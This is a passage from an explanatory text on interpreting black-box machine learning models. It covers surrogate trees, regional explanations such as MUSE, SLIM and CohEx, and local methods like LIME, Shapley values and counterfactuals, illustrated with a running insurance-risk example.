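| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

All the methods except Kumo-Tabular benefited from tuning and from blending several versions. The gaps are relative, not percentage points of accuracy, so a gap of about 20% is roughly the difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

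The EBM beat the random forest, a kind of black box that many surrogates in the research literature are built to explain. It was also fairly close to CatBoost, although the ratings imply that CatBoost would beat it on about 70% of data sets and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. Kumo-Tabular belongs to a newer family of models that train on many other tables in advance and then predict from examples of the new task. These models have widened the gap between interpretable models and black boxes since Rudin wrote.

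The leaderboard does not quite test Rudin's claim because it uses fixed data sets. Erickson and colleagues note that designing better features could change the ranking. Rudin objects to such comparisons because, in practice, people who can understand a model notice faults in the data and correct them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while reworking the data brought significant improvements.

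On some problems the gap almost disappears. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for a pretrained model. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets with more features, but that this advantage had narrowed over time.

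A model can also be hard to understand even when people can inspect how it combines data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a pretrained model that predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes, and anyone can inspect the weights. Its accuracy over 55 data sets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of a comparable black-box model. The manager could see which past customers influenced a rating, but a neural network still determines which customers count as similar.

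Since the gap varies so much, an organisation has to measure it on its own problem. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves accuracy. A fair test needs more than one readable model, because no single method is reliably the best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. If the insurer's best readable model is right for 84% of 20,000 applicants and the black box for 85%, the manager has to decide whether 200 fewer errors are worth giving up a model that people can read.

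### When someone else owns the model

Many reviewers can't replace the model. A defendant's lawyer can't make a court stop using COMPAS, and a regulator often has to judge a product that a company already sells. They can only examine the model from outside, and a surrogate with known weaknesses is better than nothing.

Rudin accepts that ownership is a major obstacle. Companies profit from selling secret models, and Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it. Building a good readable model also takes time and expertise that many organisations lack. Rudin therefore suggests two laws. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even without a law, the insurer's manager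 can make that report a condition of buying the model.

### Understanding from an idealised model

Páez defends surrogates differently, arguing that a description can help people understand something even if its details are false. Physicists, for example, explain how gases behave with a model in which molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Páez holds that people understand a system if they can use it and work out what would happen if things were different. A simple surrogate can give them that ability even though it leaves out most of the original model and may not use the same features.

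Páez requires that a surrogate approximate the original model's performance reasonably well and that its makers test with users whether people can interpret it. Makers often skip such tests. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating one type of explanation, of which only 36 included user studies.

These conditions answer part of Rudin's objection, because a reviewer can learn something useful from an imperfect copy. But the parking tree fails Páez's own test of understanding. If a city resident asks how renting a garage would affect their rating, the tree predicts a low rating, while the model would still give a high one. To answer questions like this, the surrogate has to match the model on the changed cases people ask about, as well as on past applicants.

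Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree extracted by Bastani and colleagues to decide which habits to change, such as smoking. Before a clinic gives a patient that advice, the analyst should change the smoking entry in a copy of the patient's record, run the copy through the original random forest, and see whether the predicted risk falls. If it does, a doctor still has to judge whether quitting would prevent diabetes.

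## Examining one region of the model in depth

A surrogate short enough to read leaves out most of what the original model does, and the reviewer can't tell from the surrogate alone whether the missing part matters. One remedy is to make the explanation interactive, so that the reviewer can examine particular areas in more detail until satisfied. After reading the overall summary, the insurer's manager might ask for more detail about drivers under 25, ask the analyst to rearrange the summary around postcode, or ask what would happen if an applicant had a garage.

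However, a wrong answer can satisfy a manager as easily as a right one, so it matters where the extra detail comes from.

### Querying the original model again

Detail about a region has to come from the original model. Suppose one leaf of the insurer's surrogate tree rates drivers under 25 with no recent claims as low risk. The leaf covers 1,200 of the 20,000 past applicants, and the original model rates 900 of them low and 300 high. The manager wants to know how the original model treats the city drivers in this group. If the analyst looks up the surrogate's answers, every one is "low", because the leaf has only one answer. The same is true of city drivers with sports cars or any other subset, so more lookups won't show which drivers the original model rates high.

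Suppose the analyst instead fits a new tree to only the original model's ratings of these 1,200 people. The new tree might split on postcode and then on type of car. Say 280 of the drivers have both a city postcode and a sports car, and the model rates 260 of them high. A tree that rates those 280 high and everyone else low disagrees with the original model about 20 of the 280 and 40 of the others. Agreement within the region rises from 75% to 95%, and the manager learns about a combination that the first tree left out.

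An analyst with query access can add realistic applicants who meet the leaf's conditions. If only a log is available, the analyst has to use the 1,200 records for both fitting and testing.

The new tree is still a surrogate, so the analyst has to measure its fidelity again inside the region. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring surrogate rules. The tool measures each rule's fidelity only on the cases that rule covers, and the user sets the required fidelity, coverage and length. A strict fidelity setting may leave some applicants without any rule, but the manager can at least see where no short description works.

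### Regions that the reviewer names

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) lets the reviewer decide which features define the regions. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) builds it on the two-level rule sets described earlier. The outer rules define regions, and the inner rules describe what the original model does in each one.

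1. The analyst runs the original model on a set of cases and records its answers.
2. A program lists the combinations of conditions, such as "under 25 and no claims", that hold for at least 1% of the cases. These are the candidates for both levels.
3. The reviewer can name features of interest. MUSE then allows only those features in the outer rules.
4. MUSE searches for the outer and inner rules that together get the best score.

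In the paper's main example, a neural network labels people as depressed or healthy from their health records. A doctor wants to know whether the network works differently for patients with different exercise and smoking habits, and names those two features. The outer rules then separate, say, smokers who don't exercise from non-smokers who do. Within each group, the inner rules list the other conditions that go with a label of "depressed" or "healthy". If the doctor names no features, MUSE selects the regions automatically.

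Apart from constants that don't affect the choice, the score in step 4 is

w₁ × cases covered − w₂ × disagreements − w₃ × overlaps − w₄ × conditions − w₅ × shared features

The first four terms are those described earlier for rule sets, and the analyst again chooses the weights. A feature is shared if it appears in both an outer rule and an inner one. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules and 5 regions.

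Suppose a candidate rule with three conditions fits 650 of the insurer's applicants, 50 of whom another rule already covers, and disagrees with the model on 60. With every weight set to 1, adding the rule changes the score by 600 − 60 − 100 − 3 = 437, where the 100 is the overlap of 50 counted once for each rule. The rule's length hardly matters, because an extra condition lowers the score by no more than one disagreement does. To get rules short enough that a manager will read them, the analyst has to give length a much larger weight.

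The penalty on shared features keeps the two levels distinct, but it can hide differences within a region. If the manager names age and one region is "under 25", MUSE avoids using age again inside that region, so it may not show that the model treats 18-year-olds much worse than 24-year-olds. The 1% limit can also hide small groups. Among 20,000 applicants, MUSE can't use a combination that fits fewer than 200 people as an outer or inner rule, although an outer and an inner rule together can describe a smaller group.

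When the manager names new features, MUSE refits the rules to the original model's recorded predictions, so mistakes in the previous summary don't carry over. But MUSE doesn't generate new cases, so a region with few records stays poorly described.

On depression records from about 33,000 people, MUSE's rules matched a five-layer neural network on about 80% of cases with an average of 10 conditions per rule, which is still a lot to read. The other methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well. Lakkaraju and colleagues also simulated reviewers' requests by picking features of interest at random 100 times. They compared MUSE with two methods that first divided the cases by every combination of those features and then built rules for each part. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than one and 38% fewer than the other, probably because it can keep two combinations in one region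 when the model treats them alike.

### How well people read MUSE explanations

In an online test, each of 33 people saw an explanation of the depression network from one of three methods and answered five questions about it. One question asked whether they could be sure that a 65-year-old woman would get the label "healthy", and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with customised MUSE explanations, whose outer rules used the features in the question.

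| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE, not customised | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Rule set with one level | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If 11 readers used each of the three methods in the first test, they gave 55 answers per method, and customising led to about two more correct answers. The time saved is better evidence, since customising cut answering time by about half. But the researchers chose the right features for each question in advance, whereas a manager has to work out which ones to use.

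The researchers also marked the answers against the explanation, not the neural network. If an explanation agrees with the network on 85% of patients and a reader applies it correctly 98.3% of the time, the reader would predict the network's label correctly for only about 84% of patients.

### A small formula in each region

A model-based tree splits the data into regions, each with its own leaf. Each leaf has a small formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, that shows how the score changes gradually within the region.

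An algorithm called SLIM chooses each split by trying all the possibilities. For every candidate, it fits one formula g_L to the cases on the left and another, g_R, to the cases on the right, then calculates

Σ_left (f(x) − g_L(x))² + Σ_right (f(x) − g_R(x))²

where f(x) is the original model's output. It keeps the split with the smallest total.

Suppose half of the insurer's applicants are under 25, and annual mileage is spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 in both age groups. The model's risk score rises by 1 point per 1,000 miles for the young drivers and falls by 1 point per 1,000 miles for the others. A single formula with a separate starting score for each age group but the same mileage effect for everyone has an average squared error of about 33. Splitting the applicants at 10,000 miles reduces the error to about 8, while splitting them by age reduces it to zero because one straight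 line fits each group exactly. SLIM therefore splits by age, and the manager sees two formulas in which mileage has opposite effects.

An algorithm that split on mileage would have to keep splitting, since each round of halving only cuts the error to a quarter. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in simulations that compared SLIM with CTree and two other algorithms, GUIDE and MOB, which also use a statistical test to pick the feature first. In one simulation, four regions with a simple formula in each described the true pattern completely. When the original model was a boosted ensemble of trees, SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four leaves in all 100 runs at the reported setting. MOB and CTree mostly split on the feature whose effect varied, rather than on the features that determined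 how it varied, and ended up with many more leaves and lower fidelity.

In another simulation, the effect of one feature changed smoothly with the value of another, so there were no natural regions to find. All four algorithms could reach an R² of about 0.99 against the boosted ensemble, but they used 11 to 14 leaves on average to do so. With a stricter stopping rule, SLIM used about two leaves and still reached 0.96. A manager would probably learn more from two formulas than from fourteen, as long as the analyst also reports the lower R².

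MOB and CTree gave more stable regions in some of the tests. Herbinger and colleagues measured stability by taking pairs of cases and checking whether two trees, trained on slightly different data, matched in whether they put each pair in the same region. They recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups. For smooth interactions they recommend MOB or CTree, but also advise trying an additive model with pairs of features. The interactions were specified in advance for all the original models in these simulations, and real models may be much messier. For example, if a model's effects are curved, a tree with straight-line formulas will split just to follow the curves.

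Using curves in each region avoids that problem. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that also helps the reviewer decide which features need regions. For every feature, it calculates how much the average curve changes the prediction and how far individual cases depart from that curve. If a feature scores high on both, the average curve leaves out important differences between cases.

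In their example, a neural network predicts hourly bicycle rentals. One curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. The hour of the day has the largest effect, and individual cases also vary most around its curve. When the program splits this curve by type of day, working days have two commuting peaks and other days have a single leisure peak. With this split and a few others, the curves reproduce 90.2% of the variance. The program rejects splits that add little after other splits. For example, splitting the curve for the working-day feature would add 5.5 percentage points by itself, but nothing after the hour curve is split.

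The typical difference between these curves and the network is about 31% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions, and the differences may be concentrated in a few kinds of day. Gkolemis and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that someone who studies the curves understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour.

### Grouping cases with similar explanations

Analysts can also build regions from explanations of single cases, which show how much each feature contributed to the model's output for that case. They group cases with similar explanations and describe each group. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that some researchers call regional explanations "cohort explanations", which is a common name for this approach.

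*VINE* (2019) treats a regional explanation as an exception to the model's overall behaviour. The manager would read that risk falls with mileage, except for drivers in a particular group. A reviewer then has to remember only one general pattern and a few exceptions.

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lets the user adjust the groups. The program clusters the explanations and shows them as points on a map, where the user can merge groups or draw around points to make a new one. An expert at a financial company used it to study a neural network that accepted or rejected 6,600 credit applicants. Recent credit enquiries and late payments mattered most in one group, and the average age of the applicant's accounts mattered most in another. Three more groups each had their own main reasons.

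Before finding these five groups, the expert removed another group as a form of data cleaning, because no feature had a large weight in its explanations. A reviewer should instead look at those applicants first, because the network decided their cases too and the method could not explain those decisions. In a later experiment, the expert added meaningless random features to the data, and these features seemed to matter most in the groups whose decisions had no clear explanation.

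The map was also hard to read. Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists, who asked where the axes were and what a point's position meant. Nearby points have similar explanations, but the directions have no simple meaning. A manager would probably find the map no easier to read.

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) avoids this by describing each region with ranges of values. The method starts with a box that contains every allowed combination of values and calculates an explanation at each corner. If the explanations differ by more than a chosen limit, it cuts the box in two across the feature where they differ most. It repeats this for each new box, then merges boxes with similar explanations. In a heart-disease example, one region covers patients aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364. In that region, cholesterol has a weight of 0.68 and age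 has a weight of 0.26. Another region consists of three separate boxes, which makes it much harder to describe in words.

Averaged over four kinds of model, the maps matched the model's answers on 86% of test points for heart disease and 88% for diabetes, while three other methods scored between 49% and 62%. But the test points were drawn uniformly from the whole box, so many may not resemble real patients. The corners may not resemble real patients either, and their number doubles with every feature, so ten features give 1,024 corners. Agreement at four corners is also weak evidence about the middle of the box. If the insurer's model treated the youngest and oldest drivers alike but penalised those in their forties, the method might never cut the box by age.

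Chowdhury and colleagues compared their maps with MUSE in a test with 10 students, and this time they checked predicted labels against the original model. Students were 8.5% more accurate at predicting the label with MUSE. They were 46% more accurate at naming the main features in a region with the maps, but the researchers took the correct answers from LIME, a single-case method that their maps approximate. Seven of the ten students found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand.

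### Behaviour that leaks in from outside

An explanation of a group can include behaviour from outside it, even if every calculation is exact. Suppose the insurer's model adds 2 points per 1,000 miles for business drivers, who make up 30% of applicants, and ignores mileage for private drivers. One private driver covers 10,000 miles more than average. A common way to explain the driver's score is with Shapley values, which reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the expected output. In half of these orders, mileage comes before the type of driver, when the calculation still allows a 30% chance that this is a business driver. If the features are independent, mileage gets

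½ × 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 3 points

although it affects no private driver at all. If an analyst averages such values over private drivers with high mileage, the manager will see an effect that doesn't exist in that group. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that this can happen in any model made of separate linear pieces, and show that LIME has the same weakness.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule about going back to the original model. The method groups the cases, recalculates every explanation using only the cases in its group, regroups the cases by their new explanations, and repeats. To test it, the researchers changed a model's behaviour outside each group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. On bicycle rentals, the average change was 0.50 for their method and between 2.5 and 3.6 for the other methods.

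The groups themselves were less reliable. On a scale where 100% means that repeated runs produce identical groups, their method scored 44% on the same data, while a method that splits cases with a tree scored 100%. An insurer could get a fair explanation of each group in one run and a different set of groups in the next. If a manager wants to refer to a region in an approval document, the analyst should write its definition as a rule and keep it fixed.

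Amoukou and Brunel propose another remedy, grouping cases by how much worse the predictions become when an analyst trains a model without each feature. The method needs true outcomes and a new model for every feature left out. It shows which features help predict accidents among private drivers, for example, but not exactly how the insurer's existing model uses them.

### Regions chosen by people and by algorithms

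A manager who has to defend how young drivers are treated must examine that group, whether or not an algorithm flags it as unusual. But when people choose regions themselves, they look where they already expect trouble. For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed an expert who had studied disparities in medical records with thousands of diagnosis codes. The expert's team used the codes that earlier research had linked to disparities, so they had little chance of discovering new disparities. Nobody would have thought to check the diabetes model's predictions for patients over 50 with high cholesterol and fungal nail infections, where Bastani and colleagues' tree revealed a dangerous pattern.

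An algorithm can search combinations that nobody would think of, but it only finds regions that stand out on the measure it uses. If the insurer's model penalises city postcodes equally at every age and for every type of car, a search for groups with different explanations may find nothing, because the fault is the same in every group.

| Fault in the original model | Region the reviewer chooses | Region an algorithm finds |
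|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of a group the reviewer worries about | Likely to show it | May miss it if the group is small or spread over several regions |
| A strange pattern in an unexpected combination | Usually misses it | May find it |
| The same bad rule for everybody | Can show it in any region | May miss it, since no region stands out |
| Unfair treatment of a group the data don't identify | Misses it | Can't name the group |

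Algorithms also suggest faults that aren't there. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photos on which an image-recognition model did badly, and asked them to describe what the photos in each group had in common. The researchers then tested each description on other photos that fitted it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. When the groups were random selections of the model's mistakes, 35% of the students' descriptions were correct. When the groups came from two algorithms, 49% and 73% were correct, and only the second algorithm was clearly better than random selection.

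Even when at least 15 of the 20 photos in a group fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the algorithms' groups in general. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the algorithms look for errors, they may select photos of one kind that the model gets wrong and leave out those it gets right. A group of photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong doesn't show that it usually fails on such photos. For three-quarters of the groups, the three students who saw the photos didn't all give the same description.

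The same thing can happen with a surrogate. Suppose an algorithm finds 50 applicants whose ratings the insurer's surrogate gets wrong, and 40 of them drive vans. The manager may conclude that the surrogate fails for vans. But if 800 applicants drive vans and the surrogate is wrong about 48 of them, its error rate for vans is 6%, compared with 5% for everyone. The analyst has to first describe the region in words, then draw new applicants who fit the description and run both models on them.

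Testing on fresh applicants also helps guard against chance findings. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on 5% of applicants at random, a group of 40 should contain about two disagreements. Among 1,000 such groups, about 14 will contain six or more by chance, and an algorithm that ranks groups by disagreement will put those at the top.

Sivaraman and colleagues combine the two approaches in a program that suggests groups and lets the user edit the rules that define them. In a study with 13 data scientists, participants particularly valued the unexpected features that the algorithm found, and they used the editing tools to see how much each condition contributed. A manager can ask an analyst to do the same. If an algorithm finds that the model gives many high ratings to drivers under 25 with a city postcode and a sports car, the analyst can remove one condition at a time and get the original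 model's ratings for each wider group. If the share of high ratings stays the same without the city postcode, the manager can ask about the sports car instead of the postcode.

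## Linking single decisions to the overall summary

Applicants complain to an insurer about individual decisions. For example, a 22-year-old with a sports car might ask why the company rated them high risk. The manager needs a local explanation of that decision, and then needs to know whether the decision fits the overall summary or is an exception.

Analysts mostly use three kinds of local explanation, which can give different numbers for the same decision. To compare them, suppose the original model uses only age and type of car, gives the risk scores below, and rates anyone who scores 50 or more as high risk. The applicant scores 80.

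| | Sports car | Other car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 80 | 40 |
| 25 and over | 30 | 20 |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple formula to the original model's behaviour near one case. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document, and runs them through the original model. It then looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

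Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case, z is an altered copy, f is the original model and D measures how far the copy is from the case. The weight π(z) shrinks with distance, and σ sets how quickly. The analyst also limits the number of features in g, often to six or ten.

The applicant's record has only four possible versions, one for each cell of the table. If D counts the changed features and σ is 1.2, a copy with one change gets about half the weight of the original record, and the copy with both changes about a sixteenth. With one copy of each version, the best-fitting formula gives 46 points to being under 25 and 36 to the sports car. If all four versions are weighted equally, it gives 35 and 25, because older drivers, for whom the car matters much less, then count for more. Both results are correct for their own σ, so the analyst should report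 σ and show how the explanation changes with it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words to classify any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also applied it to a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-back posts. The explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader without technical training can see that a word from a message header is a bad reason to classify a post as being about atheism.

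Sometimes no short weighted sum approximates the original model well, even for inputs close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum matches the model on the altered copies of the case and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share a team's winnings among its players. For feature j, the value is

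φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than j, |S| is the size of the set, and p is the total number of features. In the common version used here, v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants. The fraction is the share of possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

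Suppose 20% of applicants are under 25 and 10% drive sports cars, independently of age. The average score is then 25.6. It is 44 for people under 25 and 40 for people with sports cars. With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Age adds | Car adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 44 − 25.6 = 18.4 | 80 − 44 = 36 |
| Car first | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 25.6 = 14.4 |
| Average | 29.2 | 25.2 |

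The two values add up to 54.4, the gap between 80 and 25.6. But a manager could easily misread the 29.2 as how far the score would fall if the applicant were older. In fact, at 25 the applicant would score 30, a fall of 50 points. The values also depend on who else applies. If half of all applicants were under 25, age would get only 18 points for the same applicant and model.

### Counterfactuals

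A counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that alters the decision. *ReasonX* quotes a formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, which looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person would prefer, and d is the distance from the real case. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance d. One distance in *ReasonX* scales each numerical feature so that its full range counts as 1, and counts any change of category as 1. If ages run from 18 to 90, turning 25 is a change of 3/72, or 0.04, while changing the type of car counts as 1. The nearest counterfactual is therefore turning 25, which is correct but doesn't help someone who needs insurance now. If the analyst holds age fixed, the nearest counterfactual is changing the type of car.

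| Explanation | Result for this applicant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (σ = 1.2) | Age 46, car 36 | Which features matter most near this applicant? |
| Shapley values | Age 29, car 25 | Why does this score differ from the average? |
| Counterfactual, age fixed | Another car gives a low rating | What would have to change to alter the decision? |

A manager replying to the applicant probably wants the counterfactual. A manager who suspects that the model gives age too much weight should start with LIME or Shapley values, then rerun the original model with a different age.

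### Choosing a few representative cases

Nobody will read 20,000 local explanations, so an analyst summarizing them has to select some or merge them. Ribeiro and colleagues select a few cases whose explanations together include the most important features. They measure each feature's importance as the square root of its total weight, ignoring signs, across all the explanations. A program then picks one case at a time, always the one that adds the most importance from features not yet included.

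Suppose there are ten applicants, and a feature has a weight of 1 in each explanation that mentions it. Past claims appear in nine explanations, age appears in four of those nine, and mileage and postcode appear only in the tenth. The importances of these four features are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The program first picks an applicant whose explanation mentions both past claims and age, which adds 5 to the total. A second applicant like that would add nothing, so it picks the tenth, which adds 2. This greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

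To test how well the program selected cases, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between two versions of the religion model. The original was 94.0% accurate on held-back posts but only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages. The researchers had removed many of the misleading words from the other version, which was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. Each person saw six explanations of up to six words for each version, and 100 people took part in each condition. Most people chose the edited version, which was more accurate on the web pages despite its lower accuracy on the held-back posts. They chose it more often when the program had selected the cases than when the cases were random.

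However, the selection rule counts a feature as shown after one appearance. In the insurer's model, higher mileage might raise the predicted risk for young drivers but lower it for older ones. One young driver's case would then be enough for the rule to count mileage as shown, and the manager might never see the opposite effect for older drivers.

### A tree of explanations

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri et al., 2020) instead describes a method that merges explanations gradually. It builds a tree with one local explanation at each leaf, explanations of groups in the middle and one global explanation at the top. This tree differs from a surrogate decision tree, whose branches are questions about the applicant.

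The method gives every case i its own list of feature weights, θ_i, and minimises the sum of three parts:

- the weighted squared error near each case, as in LIME
- a penalty on large weights, which keeps each explanation short
- β × Σ w_ij × ‖θ_i − θ_j‖, a penalty on differences between the explanations of linked cases

When β is 0, the third part vanishes and every case has its own LIME explanation. As the program raises β, similar explanations become identical first, and the program groups their cases. Suppose mileage adds 1.0 point per 1,000 miles for one driver and 1.4 for another, and the error from changing either number is the square of the change. Both numbers become 1.2 when β reaches 0.4. The explanation for a driver with an effect of −1 would become identical to theirs only at a much higher β.

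The numbers w_ij determine which cases the program links. In their experiments, Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the cases by the original model's output and linked each one to its neighbours in that order. This can link people who have similar scores for different reasons, such as a young driver in a sports car and an older one with three past claims. They warn that the links strongly affect the lower levels of the tree and that users must choose them carefully.

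The researchers compared the multilevel tree with Ribeiro's selection of cases and with a two-step method, which clusters finished LIME explanations without checking the clusters against the original model. They used five data sets, with a random forest and a neural network on each, and measured how well each explanation predicted the change in the original model's output between a baseline input and a new case. The multilevel tree had the lowest error in seven of the ten comparisons and the second lowest in the other three. Its error was 11% lower than case selection's for forests and 34% lower for networks. Compared with the two-step method, its error was 2% lower for forests and 8% lower for networks. These figures average over every level of the tree, so they don't show how accurate the top few explanations are, the ones a manager would read.

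A study with 30 data scientists from three companies, none of them finance experts, directly tested a high level of the tree. Each participant saw four group explanations, produced by one of the three methods, of a random forest that predicted whether people would repay a loan. They then matched ten new applications to the groups and guessed the forest's predicted probability of repayment.

| Method | Applications matched to the right group (of 10) | Mean squared error | Typical error |
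|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel tree | 7.5 | 0.033 | 18 points |
| Selected cases | 2.9 | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Two-step clustering | 0.7 | 0.109 | 33 points |

Random matching would get 2.5 right, so the selected cases barely helped and the two-step groups misled people. If the forest's predictions were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, someone who always answered 50% would have a typical error of 29 points. With the multilevel tree the error was 18 points, which is better but still large for deciding on a loan.

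Ramamurthy and colleagues also showed an oil pump expert a tree explaining a neural network that predicted one kind of failure. The expert noticed that two of the tree's groups contained the same type of pump from different groups of manufacturers, whose pumps behaved differently. In a second trial, the researchers linked the cases using four manufacturer groups that the expert had named, and the method returned those four groups. This is much weaker evidence than the first result, because the links were already based on those groups.

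### Replacing hundreds of formulas with five

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that a formula fitted around one case often works for many others. Their procedure therefore keeps a small set of these formulas and discards the rest.

The analyst builds several hundred local formulas and calculates each one's error on every case. A program then adds formulas to the set one at a time. It can choose the formula that brings the most new cases within an error limit, the one that lowers the average error most, or a balance of the two. Suppose formula A comes within 5 points of the insurer's model for 60% of applicants, B for 50% and C for 35%. If B would add only 5% of applicants to those A covers and C would add 30%, the program takes A and then C, which together cover 90%.

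Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the procedure on 12 data sets with several kinds of local explanation. In the examples they highlight, five formulas imitated the original model on new cases almost as accurately as the full set of 500, and sometimes more accurately. Using more than five helped little. For simulated particle collisions, they reduced 500 formulas to four, whose weights were consistent with physical theory about which particles produce wider sprays of debris.

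The coverage figures are easier to achieve than they look. A case counts as covered if any formula in the set comes within the limit, and the program identifies that formula by comparing them all with the original model's answer. Five formulas that each gave a constant score (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90) would together come within 10 points of every score from 0 to 100 without explaining any of them.

Someone has to choose a formula for a new applicant before knowing the answer. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the formula assigned to the most similar past case. On census income data, a single global formula matched the original model better for new people than the full set of local formulas did, although it stayed within the limit for only about 60% of cases.

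The procedure also does not require the people assigned to one formula to be similar, so they may have nothing obvious in common. Before showing the five formulas to a manager, the analyst should find a readable rule for assigning people to formulas, such as "drivers under 25 use formula A", and measure the error when that rule is used on new applicants.

### From a surprising case back to the rule it breaks

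A manager often starts from a decision that looks wrong. Suppose a rule in the surrogate tree gives drivers under 25 with no recent claims a low rating, but the original model rated one of them high. The manager should first check the rule's agreement rate. If it is 75%, one driver in four is an exception, and the analyst should build a separate surrogate for that group. If it is 99%, this driver is unusual, and the analyst should check the record for a typing error or a rare combination of features.

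The next step is to find out what separates the driver from people whom the rule describes correctly. *ReasonX* lets an analyst query a surrogate tree using constraints. The program treats each path as a set of inequalities, such as "age < 25", and adds the analyst's conditions, such as "the postcode stays the same". It returns the paths that satisfy them all, or reports that there are none. The analyst can also leave a feature blank, such as a driver's unknown mileage, and the program can return the mileage ranges that lead to each rating.

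In one demonstration, an analyst asks why a tree predicts an income of at most $50,000 for a 19-year-old man. The program returns the rule for his leaf, which requires capital gains of at most $5,119, an age of at most 30 and limited education. Two other rules would lead to a higher prediction. When the analyst holds the man's age fixed, only one of them remains, and the nearest case that satisfies it has capital gains just above $5,119.

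*ReasonX* can partly check such answers against the original model by drawing 10,000 inputs that satisfy a rule and counting how often the original model gives the predicted answer. But it draws them evenly across the allowed ranges, so many may not resemble real people.

A test for bias on the same census data shows why this check is needed. For 1,000 people, the researchers checked whether changing only the person's sex could reverse the prediction. It could for 6.9% of them with a three-level surrogate of a boosted ensemble, and for 4.8% with a five-level surrogate of the same ensemble. The three-level tree disagreed with the ensemble on 7.9% of held-back cases, so its errors could account for the entire 6.9%. An analyst who can query the ensemble should test it directly.

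*ReasonX* has no user study yet. Its queries are written for developers, so a manager would have to ask an analyst to run them.

### What counts as nearby

The choice of nearby inputs can hide a feature completely. The *ReasonX* experiments build a surrogate around one person by varying only continuous features, such as age and income, and keeping all categorical features fixed. A local tree trained on those inputs can't split on sex or type of car, however much the original model uses them. The manager might wrongly conclude from the tree that the model ignores these features.

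A narrow sample can also leave a local tree without a counterfactual. On German credit data, the local trees matched the original model on 95% of generated inputs, but the program found a counterfactual for only 65 of 100 people. The researchers attribute such failures to samples that contained no inputs with the other decision. A tree trained only on rejections can match the model on every generated input and still not show how an applicant could get a loan.

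The manager should ask which features the analyst varied, and by how much. Repeating the explanation with a wider and a narrower range also helps. If a feature's effect changes sign between the two ranges, the manager should check the actual change on the original model before quoting either result to the applicant.

### When an auditor sees only decisions and explanations

So far the analyst has been able to query the original model, but a regulator or a group of customers may have only a collection of decisions and the explanations the company supplied with them. The company might have made those explanations up, for instance to hide that postcode affected the decisions.

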